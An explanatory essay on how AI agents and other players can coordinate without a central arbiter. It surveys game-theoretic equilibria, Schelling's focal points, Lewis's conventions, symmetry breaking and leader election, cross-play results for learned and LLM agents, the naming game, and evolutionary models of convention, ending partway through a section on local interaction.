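# Can AI agents coordinate without a central arbiter? Conventions, focal points and the evidence

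## What it means to coordinate without an arbiter

Two delivery robots that meet in a corridor one robot wide have to coordinate without a central arbiter. If one backs into a doorway while the other drives through, both deliver their parcels, and it makes no difference which one waits. If both drive on, they block each other, and if both back off, neither gets through. No dispatcher is watching, neither robot outranks the other, and they cannot talk, so they need some other way to settle who goes first.

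An LLM agent is a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) that a developer has prompted to choose and carry out actions, such as editing files or booking meetings. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that several agents in one system often run the same model, with separate contexts and no shared memory. Two such agents may both start on the same bug, or each may leave it to the other. Putting a manager over them is the obvious remedy, but the question here is whether they can coordinate as peers, and what they need to do so.

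### Two games that look alike

Game theory describes such a situation by listing the players, the actions each can take, and the payoffs, which are numbers for how good each combination of actions is for each player. In the table for the narrow corridor, each cell lists robot A's payoff first and robot B's second.

| Narrow corridor | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **A waits** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

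A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per player, from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. If sᵢ is player i's choice, s₋ᵢ is everyone else's choices and uᵢ is player i's payoff, the condition is uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ) for every player i and every alternative tᵢ. The cell where A goes and B waits is an equilibrium because A's payoff would fall from 1 to 0 if A alone switched to waiting, and B's would also fall from 1 to 0 if B alone switched to going. The cell where A waits and B goes is an equilibrium for the same reason, and the other two cells are not equilibria.

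A coordination game is a situation in which each agent's best choice depends on what the others choose, and more than one joint outcome is stable. If the corridor were wide enough for two robots to fit side by side, each could keep to its own left or its own right.

| Wide corridor | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

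The wide corridor is a matching game, which agents win by choosing the same option. In the narrow corridor they win by choosing different options, so it is a role-splitting game (researchers call this "anti-coordination").

Two of the four cells in each table are Nash equilibria. Both have the same payoffs, so even a perfectly rational robot with full knowledge of the table can't work out which one to aim for. Each table also has a third equilibrium, in which each robot tosses its own fair coin to choose, but then they fail to coordinate half the time.

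More options make coordination harder. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which two players win a prize if they independently name the same number from 1 to 100. Of the 10,000 possible pairs, 100 win, and each of those is an equilibrium. Players who pick at random have a 1% chance of matching. People often converge on 1, 50 or 100, though the payoff for matching is the same for every number.

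The two corridors are almost the same game on paper, since swapping the names of B's two actions in the first table gives the second. But the swap treats A and B differently, which identical robots have trouble doing. Suppose both run the same program on the same sensor readings, and each independently picks the first action with probability p. They match with probability p² + (1 − p)² and differ with probability 2p(1 − p). These add up to 1, so any change in p that raises the chance of matching lowers the chance of differing by the same amount. If the program always picks the first action (p = 1), the robots always succeed in the wide corridor and always fail in the narrow one. On a single try in the narrow corridor, identical robots can do no better than each toss a fair coin, which succeeds half the time.

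Without an arbiter, agents need another way to achieve what game theorists call symmetry breaking, in which agents in identical positions come to act differently or a group settles on one of several equivalent options. Repeated attempts can help. If two robots each toss a coin to choose what to do, and toss again after each failure, they have less than one chance in a thousand of still being stuck after ten rounds. But with only one attempt and no coin, two identical robots will collide because they reason the same way.

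Sinishaw and colleagues found this pattern when they had copies of thirteen language models play one-shot games without communication. They told each copy that its partner ran the same model. On their scale, 0 is the score of the worst equilibrium that treats the players alike, and −1 is the worst possible outcome. Several of the smaller open-weight models, including Gemma 3 12B, scored above 0 in the matching game and below −0.5 in the role-splitting game. The two hosted frontier models did far better in the role-splitting game.

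### Arbiters and their substitutes

A central arbiter is an agent, person or program given the authority to decide between the options when the peers have not settled on one. A dispatcher who radios "A first" is an arbiter. In *Decentralized Anti-coordination Through Multi-agent Learning*, Cigler and Faltings (2014) acknowledge that a coordinator who knows every agent's preferences and all the available resources can easily tell each agent what to do, but they note that such a coordinator is not always available.

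Peers may instead have a convention, a regularity that members of a group follow because they expect the others to, even though another regularity would have worked as well. Driving on the right is the usual example, and the philosopher David Lewis gave the idea its standard form. Or they may have a focal point, the economist Thomas Schelling's term for an option that agents choose without communicating because it stands out and each expects the others to notice it. Salience is the degree to which an option stands out to a given agent. Unlike a convention, a focal point doesn't depend on an expected habit, so it can work between strangers, provided that the same thing stands out to both.

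A more mechanical substitute for an arbiter is a rule agreed beforehand, the simplest kind being something like "lowest number goes first". Boutilier's *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* discusses coordination by imposed conventions of this sort. In the textbook method, all agents know one fixed ordering of the agents and one of the actions. Each agent works out every equilibrium of the game, sorts them by those orderings, and plays its own part in the first. In the narrow corridor, if A ranks ahead of B and going ranks ahead of waiting, the first equilibrium is "A goes, B waits". Both robots compute this, so A drives on and B waits, with no messages exchanged and no decision made on the spot. But somebody had to number the robots earlier. The rule also always favours A, and it fails when two suppliers have each shipped a robot number 1.

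Cigler and Faltings start with two radios that share one channel. A radio that transmits alone earns 1, a silent radio earns 0, and if both transmit, each loses some amount c. In two of the equilibria, one radio always transmits and the other stays silent, so the channel is never wasted but one radio gets the whole payoff. In a third, both transmit at random. If c = 1, each radio then transmits half the time and earns 0 on average, the same as if it never transmitted. A shared random signal removes the favouritism of the first two equilibria.

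Radios A and B can share a channel by watching the same coin, with A transmitting on heads and B on tails. Neither gains by ignoring the coin, each gets the channel half the time on average, and no messages collide. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium. It ordinarily requires a device that recommends an action to each player, which is close to having an arbiter. Cigler and Faltings showed that a cruder signal, such as a clock reading or the decimals of a share price, is enough if the agents learn for themselves what to do at each value. They begin with random claims to channels, and after a collision each drops its claim for that value with some fixed probability. They end up with an efficient allocation for every value, and the more values the signal has, the fairer the overall result. The scheme assumes that agents follow the rule, because a radio that never drops its claim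 keeps the channel, and the others do best to stay off it.

A file system that accepts only the first write can settle the matter too. Both robots' programs try to create a file called "corridor.lock", using an instruction that fails if the file already exists. The operating system handles one request before the other. The robot that made it drives on, while the other gets an error message and waits. (Git, the tool with which programmers merge their changes, can play a similar part among coding agents.)

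This case is the hardest to classify because a program outside the robots determines the outcome, but it has no authority over the corridor. It applies the same fixed rule about files to every request, whatever its purpose, and the file means "right of way" only by the robots' convention. If the program compared the two deliveries and picked the more urgent one, it would be an arbiter.

A common training history is easier to overlook. Agents that trained together, or that are copies of one model, may share habits that nobody wrote down. Two copies of a program that always keeps right will pass each other smoothly, and an onlooker could mistake this for coordination between strangers.

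Coordination is "without an arbiter" if no party has authority to choose an option when the agents have not settled on one. The agents may use shared rules and infrastructure, but any report that they coordinated must state what they shared. A stricter test would leave little to study, because agents with no common labels, signals or past can only guess among equivalent options, while a looser test would credit agents with work their designer did, such as numbering robots.

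### Measuring coordination

For matching games the usual measure is the coordination index (CI), the chance that two players drawn at random from a group chose the same option. If mⱼ of the n players chose option j, then

CI = Σⱼ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

The bottom of the fraction counts the ways to draw one player and then a different one. The top counts the draws in which both players chose the same option. Suppose ten players split 6, 3 and 1 over three options. There are 10 × 9 = 90 possible draws. The group of six accounts for 6 × 5 = 30 matching draws, the group of three for 3 × 2 = 6, and the lone player for none, so CI = 36/90 = 0.4. (Adding up the squared shares gives 0.46, which is too high because it counts players as matching themselves.)

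A CI of 0.4 is barely better than chance with three options, where random choice gives about 0.33 on average, but impressive with ten, where random choice gives 0.1. Aharon and colleagues therefore also report a normalised index, the CI times the number of options, which is about 1 for random choice in every game.

The index measures agreement between pairs, which can misrepresent how well the whole group coordinates. Ten players who split 5 and 5 score 40/90, or 0.44, which is more than the group with a clear majority of six. In a role-splitting game, a high index indicates poor coordination because players need to choose different options. The index also doesn't show which option won. Two groups can each score a perfect 1, one by settling on left and the other on right, and fail completely when their members meet.

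A measure from reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error from rewards, detects that last failure. Self-play pairs an agent with a copy of itself or its training partner, while cross-play pairs it with an agent developed independently. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure for a two-player game. Researchers train the same method several times from different random starting points, have every agent play with every other in both positions, and enter the scores in a square table. The self-play score is the average along the diagonal, where agents meet their own training partners. The cross-play score is the average of the other cells. A large gap between the two scores shows that the agents rely on arbitrary habits from training.

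*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with ten identical levers. Two players earn a reward of 1 if they pull the same lever and nothing otherwise. Agents that train together can settle on a lever and earn 1 every time. Agents from different training runs have probably settled on different levers, and if each run's choice is arbitrary, they earn 0.1 on average when paired.

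Hu and colleagues also measured the gap in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other a limited number of hints. One type of agent averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with its training partner and 2.52 with agents from other runs of the same method. In one pairing, an agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", and its new partner took the hint to mean "play your second".

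Large drops in score with unfamiliar partners are no longer typical. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) studied zero-shot coordination, which is coordination between independently developed agents at their first meeting. They had language models write and refine strategies as program code for Overcooked V2, a cooperative cooking game. On one kitchen layout, agents trained by ordinary self-play had scored 172 with partners from the same run and 36 with partners from other runs. GPT-6 Astra's strategies scored 198 and 191. A large gap remained on a layout where partners must form a convention during play, with Claude Opus 5's strategies dropping from 209 to 120.

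Cross-play between runs of one method is a lenient test, since real strangers will not have agreed on a method. Chirra and colleagues call a high score on it necessary but not sufficient. Wolski and colleagues tested part of this concern using the cooperative card game Yokai. They built eleven versions of one training method that differed in code details, and ran each version eight times. Agents scored 4.89 on average with agents from other runs of the same version and 4.85 with agents from other versions, so the code details hardly mattered for this method in this game.

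A low cross-play score can also result from a partner playing badly. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) describes Hanabi teams that combined one Grok 3 Mini agent with agents running o4-mini. Teams of only Grok 3 Mini scored 14.9 and teams of only o4-mini scored 11.3. The mixed teams scored in between, as one would expect if skill were the main difference. A mixed score below both self-play scores would point to a different cause. Hu and colleagues' agents scored about 24 in self-play but 2.52 with each other, a drop that lack of skill can't explain.

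## Theory: how a shared expectation selects an outcome

The Hanabi agents that did badly with unfamiliar partners had each learned different expectations of how a partner would play. Theories of coordination try to explain how players form matching expectations without having trained together or talked.

### Schelling's clues

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) considers a man who loses his wife in a department store when they have not agreed on a meeting place. He can't simply predict where she will go, because she will go where she expects him to go, and she knows he is trying to predict her choice too. They need a place so obvious that each is sure the other expects to meet there.

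Schelling tried puzzles of this kind on an informal sample of people. When he asked them to match a partner by naming heads or tails, 36 chose heads and 6 chose tails. When he asked them where they would meet a stranger in New York, most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station. In a 2005 interview with the Richmond Fed, he said that his later students almost never chose it. He recalled that in the 1950s New England students often met their dates there because all the trains went to Grand Central.

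A good clue has to be both prominent and unique. The couple can't meet at the "lost and found" if the store has several. On one of Schelling's maps, with a single house and many crossroads, the eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads picked four different ones. Schelling thought that "poets may do better than logicians at this game", because finding the clue takes imagination as well as logic.

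Extra information can obscure a clue that people would otherwise use to coordinate. Schelling told pairs of people that one earned $100 a year and the other $150, and that they had to cover a $25 tax between them without talking. Most wrote down $10 and $15, in proportion to income. When he added details about family size and spending habits, most chose an equal split instead.

Focal points also work when the players want different things. Suppose two parachutists must find each other, both dislike walking, and their map has one obvious landmark. The one who landed nearer gets the shorter walk. The other may resent this but can't propose a fairer spot, so the choice is between the landmark and not meeting.

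### Lewis's definition of convention

Schelling's couple solve their problem once. Lewis wanted to know what keeps a solution going when the same problem comes up again and again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) reproduces the definition from his 1969 book. Applied to drivers who meet on a road, it makes keeping right a convention if and only if these five conditions hold, and are common knowledge, whenever drivers meet:

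1. Everyone keeps right.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to keep right.
3. Everyone has approximately the same preferences about all the possible combinations of actions.
4. Everyone prefers that everyone keep right, on condition that at least all but one do.
5. Everyone would prefer that everyone keep left, on condition that at least all but one did.

The fourth condition is stronger than Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, I may not care what you do, or may wish you would do something else. Under a Lewis convention, if all the other drivers conform, I want the last one to conform too.

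The fifth condition makes a convention arbitrary. Everybody breathes and expects others to do the same, but breathing isn't a convention because no alternative would have served as well. In his foreword to Lewis's *Convention*, the philosopher W. V. Quine described the keynote of conventionality as "a certain indifference", giving the example that the syllable "big" could have meant "small" for all we care.

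The philosopher Tyler Burge accepted that a convention must have an alternative but denied that the participants have to know about it. He imagined an isolated society whose members believe, on religious grounds, that theirs is the only possible language, and argued that they still speak it by convention. Burge's version is easier to apply to machines, since a robot that has learned to keep right may have no representation of everyone keeping left.

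Common knowledge is the most demanding part. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* contrasts this with mutual knowledge through the example of students who each arrive at class knowing that the instructor will be late. This is mutual knowledge because all of them know it, but each may think the others don't. If one student says it aloud, it becomes common knowledge.

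No finite agent can work through an endless list of beliefs one at a time. Lewis's solution was a public event that both parties see and that shows each of them that the other sees it too. If each also has reason to think that the other reasons the same way, both can infer the same things from the event about what will happen next, and every further level of belief about the other's beliefs follows. Cubitt and Sugden (2003), in *Common Knowledge, Salience and Convention*, reconstructed this argument formally because they thought later game theorists had overlooked much of what was distinctive in it.

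The philosopher Andrei Marmor thought that a convention must involve more than one agent, because people are not ignorant of their own past actions as they are of other people's. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) argues that individuals do develop conventions with themselves. Even if Marmor is right about people, his reason would not apply to an LLM agent that starts each session with no memory of the last one, because it has to guess at its own earlier habits much as a stranger would.

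### Is standing out a reason to act?

Lewis and Schelling both relied on the fact that people tend to choose what stands out. But Gilbert (1989), in *Rationality and Salience*, argued that salience alone gives a rational player no reason to do so.

In her example, a kidnapper puts two strangers, Sally and Joe, in separate cells. Each has four buttons, coloured red, blue, yellow and purple. If they press the same colour they go free, and otherwise they die. They both hear a radio item over a loudspeaker about the President's birthday party, where the tablecloths, the food and his wife's dress will all be red. Red now stands out to both of them, and each knows that it stands out to the other.

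Sally reasons that she should press red if Joe will. To predict his choice, she imagines his reasoning, but he is trying to predict hers in the same way, so neither can work out which button to press. They would both live if they both pressed red, but also if they both pressed blue.

In Gilbert's next version of the broadcast, the announcer says that Sally and Joe both have a phobia of red and will do anything to avoid it. Red now stands out even more than before, but nobody would think that is a reason to press it.

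The philosopher Jane Heal argued that choosing the salient option is rational because it is the only, or at least the most reliable, way to coordinate. Gilbert replied that it is reliable only if people in fact tend to choose what stands out, and that this tendency doesn't follow from their being rational. I think Gilbert is right, though her objection is narrow, since she allowed that agents with the right instincts could solve coordination problems every time.

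Lewis suggested that each player need only believe that the others will choose the salient option as a last resort. That belief gives each player a reason to choose it too. Gilbert found this account disturbing because everyone might then act on reasons while wrongly thinking that everyone else acts on impulse.

Schönherr (2021), in *Salience reasoning in coordination games*, objects to a later step. Suppose we have always met for lunch at McDonald's. I can use that history to predict that you will go there tomorrow. But if I know that you are also predicting my choice, then what I should expect of you depends on your prediction, and in his view our history alone is no longer evidence of what you will do. He proposes that players first apply the precedent, while suspending judgement about what their partner expects, and only then think about the partner's reasoning.

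### Three ways to supply the missing reason

*Step-by-step reasoning.* Models of this type, which include cognitive hierarchy theory, give Lewis's last-resort tendency a number. Players at level 0 choose without thinking about anyone else. Level-1 players choose the best reply to level 0, and so on upwards. (In a cognitive hierarchy, players above level 1 expect a mixture of all the lower levels.)

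In a game where two players try to pick the same one of four squares, one of them red, level-0 players might pick red with probability 0.4 and each of the others with probability 0.2. Two such players match with probability 0.4² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.28, slightly more than the 0.25 they would get by picking all four with equal probability. A level-1 player expects a level-0 partner, so it always picks red, which offers the best chance of matching. Two level-1 players therefore always match, although each expected to match only 40% of the time.

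This answers Gilbert by adding the kind of belief she said was missing. It doesn't explain where the initial lean comes from, and it fails if different players assume different leans. It also works less well when the players need different roles. If level-0 robots lean towards driving on, a level-1 robot waits, and a level-2 robot that expects a level-1 partner drives on. Robots at adjacent levels may pass each other, but two at the same level get stuck.

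In team reasoning, as proposed by the economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach, each player asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do, given what you will do?" *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?* (Goyal and Janssen, 1996) describes Sugden's version, in which each player looks for the pair of strategies that would be best for both if both did their part, and then does his own part.

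Suppose that matching on left gives each player a payoff of 10 and matching on right gives each a payoff of 1. Ordinary best-reply reasoning can't rule out right, because a player who expects the other to choose right should choose it too. Two team reasoners choose left without first predicting each other's choice, but this works only if both reason as team members. Gilbert would ask what entitles a player to expect that of the other, and defenders of team reasoning answer by rejecting the idea that rationality consists only of choosing individual best replies.

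Team reasoning alone doesn't solve the wide corridor, where keeping left and keeping right are equally good for the team. Goyal and Janssen point out that players who look for the best joint plan are sure to find the same one only when exactly one plan is best.

*Frames.* Bacharach's other idea was that players choose options under descriptions. Someone looking at Schelling's map doesn't see five unrelated points. She sees "the house" and "a crossroads", and her frame is the set of descriptions that occur to her. If there are four crossroads and nothing tells them apart, two players who follow the same description do as follows:

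| Both players choose | Chance of meeting |
|---|---|
| the house | 1 |
| a crossroads | 1/4 |
| any of the five places | 1/5 |

The five places are no longer tied. One plan is now best for the team, so team reasoning selects it. This also explains Schelling's point about uniqueness, because with three identical houses the best plan's chance of success would fall to 1/3.

Players may notice different things, so a rare feature helps only if a partner is likely to see it too. Suppose two players try to pick the same block from ten. Two blocks are plainly red, and a third, not red, has a faint scratch. If everyone picks a red block at random, pairs match half the time. If players who see the scratch pick that block and the rest pick red, a player who sees it matches with probability v, the share of partners who also see it. That player does better than if everyone picked red only when v is above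 one half.

Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics (2017) formalized frames. In their model, each player in a game gets advice from a different consultant, who works out which options remain symmetric given all the available information about the game and how it is described. The advice must form a Nash equilibrium and give symmetric options the same probability. For example, a consultant can recommend the only red square with certainty but can't single out one of three identical blue squares.

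So a unique focal point depends on strong assumptions. Aharon and colleagues list some, including that the players rank the equilibria by the same measure of salience and break ties in the same way. Two copies of one agent nearly meet these assumptions. A copy inclined to pick red also has some reason to think the other copy is too, which is evidence that Sally lacked.

### Why identical agents cannot split roles

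The same likeness is an obstacle when the agents must do different things. Computer scientists study this problem as leader election, in which exactly one of several connected computers must declare itself the leader. Aspnes, in *Leader election*, describes Dana Angluin's 1980 result that computers connected in a ring can't do this if they don't start with distinct identities.

The result applies to deterministic programs, which make no random choices. Another textbook chapter with the same name, *Leader Election*, proves it by induction for a ring whose members act in step. All the computers start in the same state. In each round they send the same messages, so they receive the same messages, do the same calculation on them and end in the same state again. If one ever declares itself the leader, they all do so at the same moment.

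Even if identical agents can exchange messages and know how many of them there are, they will take each step at the same time, whether they are proposing the same plan, deferring to each other or withdrawing.

The proof needs a symmetric network. In a star, where one computer connects to all the others, the hub can identify itself as the hub. According to *Symmetry Breaking in Anonymous Networks*, Angluin's general argument used an idea from topology to identify networks in which no leader can emerge.

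In an economics exercise from UC San Diego, three identical firms decide at the same time whether to enter a market with room for two. If all three enter, each gets 0. Otherwise, firms that enter get 9 and those that stay out get 8. The game has three equilibria in which exactly two firms enter. According to the exercise, these are arguably unattainable in a single play without a prior agreement or a precedent, because the firms have no way to know which one should stay out.

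In the remaining equilibrium, each firm enters with the same probability p. Entering pays 9(1 − p²) on average and staying out pays 8, so the two are equally good when p = 1/3. Exactly two firms then enter only 22% of the time (3 × 1/9 × 2/3), and none enter 30% of the time.

### Randomness, labels and position

Coin tossing breaks the deadlock between identical agents, but it becomes slow as their number grows. If n agents each independently choose one of n slots at random, there are nⁿ possible results, and in n! of them every agent has its own slot. The chance of success in one round is therefore n!/nⁿ.

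| Agents and slots | Chance that all differ | Average rounds if all choose again after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 10.7 |
| 10 | 0.0004 | about 2,800 |

The agents can avoid most of that delay if they can see the result of each round. An agent alone in a slot can stay there while those that collided choose again among the free slots, so the agents use a difference between them that the first round created. With three agents, this cuts the average from 4.5 rounds to about 2.6.

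Labels, such as the numbers on the delivery robots, remove the need for luck, and differences in position can serve the same purpose. Dereniowski and Pelc (2012), in *Leader Election for Anonymous Asynchronous Agents in Arbitrary Networks*, studied identical agents that move around a network whose junctions have no names. Only their starting places can distinguish them, and the agents must discover a difference in position before they can use it. They don't know the map or where they are on it, so they have to explore and pool what they learn when they meet, while an adversary controls how fast each one moves.

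People often coordinate by using differences that are plain to both sides. Lewis's example came from Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes. If both people rang back, each got a busy signal, and if both waited, they stayed disconnected. *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone* recounts that the town's convention was for the original caller to ring back. The paper also describes two drivers approaching a crossroads, where the one who will arrive first, or the one on the more important road, might keep going.

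### How the first success becomes a precedent

Players who share no names for their options can still use the history of play to choose between equally good outcomes. *Learning How to Cooperate* (Crawford and Haller, 1990) studies players with identical preferences who face the same coordination game repeatedly and can use precedents as focal points. Goyal and Janssen explain how this works in a matching game where neither player knows which of the partner's options corresponds to which of their own.

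With two options, each player chooses at random until they match. They have an even chance of matching in each round, so this takes two rounds on average. After that, the matched pair of actions stands out because it is the one that worked, and both players can repeat it.

Matching is easier with three options than with two. The players choose at random in the first round and match one time in three. If they miss, each player rules out the option they chose and the one that would have matched their partner's choice. The same option remains for both, so they are certain to match in the second round. On average, they need 1⅔ rounds. With two options, a miss rules out both, so neither stands out for the next round.

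Goyal and Janssen doubted that a first success settles what comes next. Two players who have just matched on left can keep choosing left or start alternating between left and right, and either plan coordinates them equally well if both follow it. Both plans fit the record, but if one player repeats while the other alternates, they fail on the next round. More successes don't remove the difficulty in principle, since any finite record fits infinitely many continuations.

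Goyal and Janssen made a similar point about learning by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had shown that players who learn this way come to predict each other correctly, as long as each starts by giving some probability to what the other will actually do. But suppose my partner will always choose right, and I am certain that he will eventually switch to left. If in every round I think he is more likely than not to switch now, I will always choose left and never match him. Goyal and Janssen concluded that players must already share some convention to learn a new one.

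That seems correct, but the convention they need can be minimal. A shared preference for the simplest pattern would be enough to favour repeating over alternating. Kuzmics, Palfrey and Rogers (2012) use simplicity this way in *Symmetric play in repeated allocation games*. They studied repeated games between patient players who all follow the same strategy, and picked out certain strategies as focal because they are simple and leave no way to make one player better off without hurting another. They found that requiring players to follow the same strategy hardly limits the payoffs they can reach over time. Two identical agents that want the same slot can toss coins until one of them gets it, and take turns after that.

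### Shared signals and rights of possession

Taking turns is one way to share out an advantage. Another is to follow a shared signal, as the two radios did with a coin. The economist Robert Aumann gave the general theory of such correlated equilibria in 1974. If a device draws a joint outcome from a probability distribution P and tells each player only that player's own part, the condition for equilibrium is that, for every player i, every recommended action sᵢ and every alternative tᵢ,

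Σ P(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) [uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over everything the other players might do.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two people who want to eat together, but A prefers Luigi's and B prefers Fabio's. If they meet, the one whose favourite restaurant it is earns 2 and the other earns 1. If they miss each other, both earn 0. In the equilibrium where they randomise separately, each goes to their own favourite with probability 2/3, so they meet only four times in nine and each earns 2/3 on average. If they both follow the same public coin toss instead, they always meet and each earns 3/2 on average. The philosophers Brian Skyrms and Peter Vanderschraaf proposed treating conventions in general as correlated equilibria like this one, a view that fits how drivers respond to traffic lights.

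Nobody has to install a device if the situation already supplies a signal. Sugden's example is possession. Two agents want an item worth 2, and each can fight for it or be willing to share. If both share, each gets 1. If one fights and the other doesn't, the fighter takes everything. Suppose that a fight between them costs so much that each ends up with −1. (The encyclopedia gives each fighter ½, but then fighting pays whatever the other does, and respect for possession would not be an equilibrium.)

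Now suppose both agents follow the rule "fight if you already hold the item, and otherwise give way". Neither gains by breaking it, because the holder gets 2 but would get 1 by offering to share, and the other gets 0 but would get −1 by fighting. If each is the holder half the time, both average 1, whereas identical agents with no such rule would each fight with probability ½ and average ½. The biologist John Maynard Smith studied the same rule in contests between animals and called it "bourgeois".

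The opposite rule, under which the newcomer takes the item, is also an equilibrium of this game, so the choice between the two is arbitrary in Lewis's sense. But neither rule is a convention by his definition, because a holder who fights for the item doesn't want everyone else to follow the rule. He would rather they always gave way, even when they are the holders. Sugden and several other writers therefore dropped the requirement that a convention solve a coordination problem. Verbeek also argues in *Conventions and Moral Norms* (2008) that conventions can emerge where interests conflict.

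The rule requires the two agents to agree about who the holder is. When both believe they were there first, both fight. With the payoffs above, the possession rule still does better than separate coin tosses as long as this happens in fewer than a quarter of their meetings.

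## Theory: how repeated local encounters produce a convention

Two agents can settle on the possession rule, or on its opposite, by repeating whichever worked first. This is harder in a larger group, because an agent's next partner may have first succeeded with a different rule. An agent that adjusts to one partner may then fail to coordinate with the next, and no agent sees the whole group.

### The naming game

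Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues, in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, introduced a very simple model of such a group, now called the minimal naming game. N agents need a name for one object. Each keeps an inventory of names, which starts empty. In every game the model picks two agents at random, one as speaker and the other as hearer, and they follow these rules:

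1. The speaker says a name picked at random from its inventory. If its inventory is empty, it invents a new name.
2. If the hearer already has that name, the game succeeds, and both agents delete all their other names.
3. If the hearer doesn't have it, the game fails, and the hearer adds the name to its inventory.

The agents get no reward for group-wide agreement and keep no record of how often each name has worked. A run with four agents, P, Q, R and S, might go like this:

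| Game | Speaker to hearer | Name | Result | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P to Q | bix (new) | fails | bix | bix | – | – |
| 2 | R to S | lum (new) | fails | bix | bix | lum | lum |
| 3 | Q to R | bix | fails | bix | bix | bix, lum | lum |
| 4 | S to P | lum | fails | bix, lum | bix | bix, lum | lum |
| 5 | R to P | bix | succeeds | bix | bix | bix | lum |
| 6 | P to S | bix | fails | bix | bix | bix | bix, lum |
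| 7 | Q to S | bix | succeeds | bix | bix | bix | bix |

After game 4 the two names are equally common. R knows both and happens to say "bix", which breaks the tie. If R had said "lum", then P, R and S would have held only "lum", and Q would have been the only exception.

Every run eventually ends in consensus. From any state, one agent might happen to speak twice to each of the others, using the same name every time. After those 2(N − 1) games (six in a group of four), everybody holds only that name. This sequence is very unlikely in a large group, but its probability is never zero, so the chance of avoiding consensus shrinks towards zero as the games go on. Once everyone shares one name, agents can't introduce another under the rules.

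Simulated groups of 1,000 agents went through three phases. First, speakers with empty inventories invented names, about 500 on average (N/2 for N agents). Those names then spread among the agents, so inventories grew while nearly every game failed. Finally, the inventories overlapped enough for games to succeed. Agents deleted names after each success, and the success rate rose sharply from near zero to 100%.

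A rough calculation gives the peak size of the inventories. Suppose each agent holds k of the N/2 names in circulation. A hearer then knows the speaker's name with probability 2k/N. A success deletes about 2k names from the two agents' combined inventories, while a failure adds one. Since most games still fail at this stage, gains and losses balance when (2k/N) × 2k ≈ 1, which gives k ≈ √N/2, or about 50 names each in a group of 10,000.

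The total number of games before N agents reach consensus grows as N^1.5. A group 100 times larger therefore needs about 1,000 times as many games, but only ten times as many per agent. The final jump to agreement also takes up a smaller share of the total time as the group grows. Many of the games are spent eliminating surplus names. When Baronchelli, Loreto and Steels started half the agents with one name and half with another, and allowed no inventions, the number of games grew only as N log N (*In-depth analysis of the Naming Game dynamics*, 2008).

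Small changes to the rules can prevent a group from settling on one name. *A gentle introduction to the minimal Naming Game* (Baronchelli, 2017) describes a version in which agents delete their other names after a success only with some probability. Below a critical value of that probability, two names survive side by side indefinitely, and at still lower values more do. Whether the speaker learns that it was understood matters much less. If only the hearer updates after a success, the time to consensus grows with group size at the same rate as when both update, so a speaker could address all its neighbours at once without waiting for replies.

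### When one convention pays better

Naming-game agents don't care which name wins. Economists have modelled agents that do care, and that choose by looking at what others have done.

Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, showed that a group can learn to coordinate without the common knowledge that Lewis's definition requires. In his model, called adaptive play, random members of a large population meet in each period. Each looks at a sample of past play and chooses the best reply to it, but occasionally makes a mistake. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, studied a similar process, in which successful actions spread through a finite group while random "mutations" keep disturbing play. In both models, the occasional errors greatly reduce the number of conventions that last.

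Consider a matching game with these payoffs to each player:

| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays A** | 2 | 0 |
| **Agent plays B** | 0 | 1 |

If a share q of an agent's partners play A, then A yields 2q on average and B yields 1 − q, so A is the better reply when q is above one third.

Now take a simplified group of ten agents. In each round, every agent sees what all ten did in the last round and plays the best reply, except that each independently has a 1% chance of playing the other action by mistake. If the group's convention is B, at least four agents have to err in the same round to make A the best reply for everyone, which happens about once in 500,000 rounds. If the convention is A, at least seven have to err together to make B the best reply, which happens about once in 860 billion rounds. Over a long enough history, the group would spend only about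 one round in 1.7 million at B.

Young calls an equilibrium like A stochastically stable, which means the group plays it almost all the time in the long run when mistakes are very rare.

The long run can be very long. At one round a second, the ten agents would take about six days to leave B. With 100 agents, 34 would have to err in the same round, and the average wait would be more than 10^41 rounds, far longer than the age of the universe. Anyone watching a group that began at B would therefore see only B, even though the theory is correct that such a group will almost always play A in the long run.

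The economist Glenn Ellison showed in 1993 that local interaction can remove most of this delay. Suppose the 100 agents stand in a ring, and each responds only to its two neighbours. If one neighbour plays A, then half of an agent's partners play A, which is more than the third needed for the agent to choose A. If two adjacent agents both play A by mistake, each gives the other a reason to continue, and their outer neighbours join them in the next round. The block of A players grows by two each round and fills the ring in 49 rounds. Some adjacent pair makes this mistake about once in 100 rounds, and that wait does not depend on how many agents would have to err in a fully mixed group. A block of B players in a ring of A players instead shrinks from its ends.

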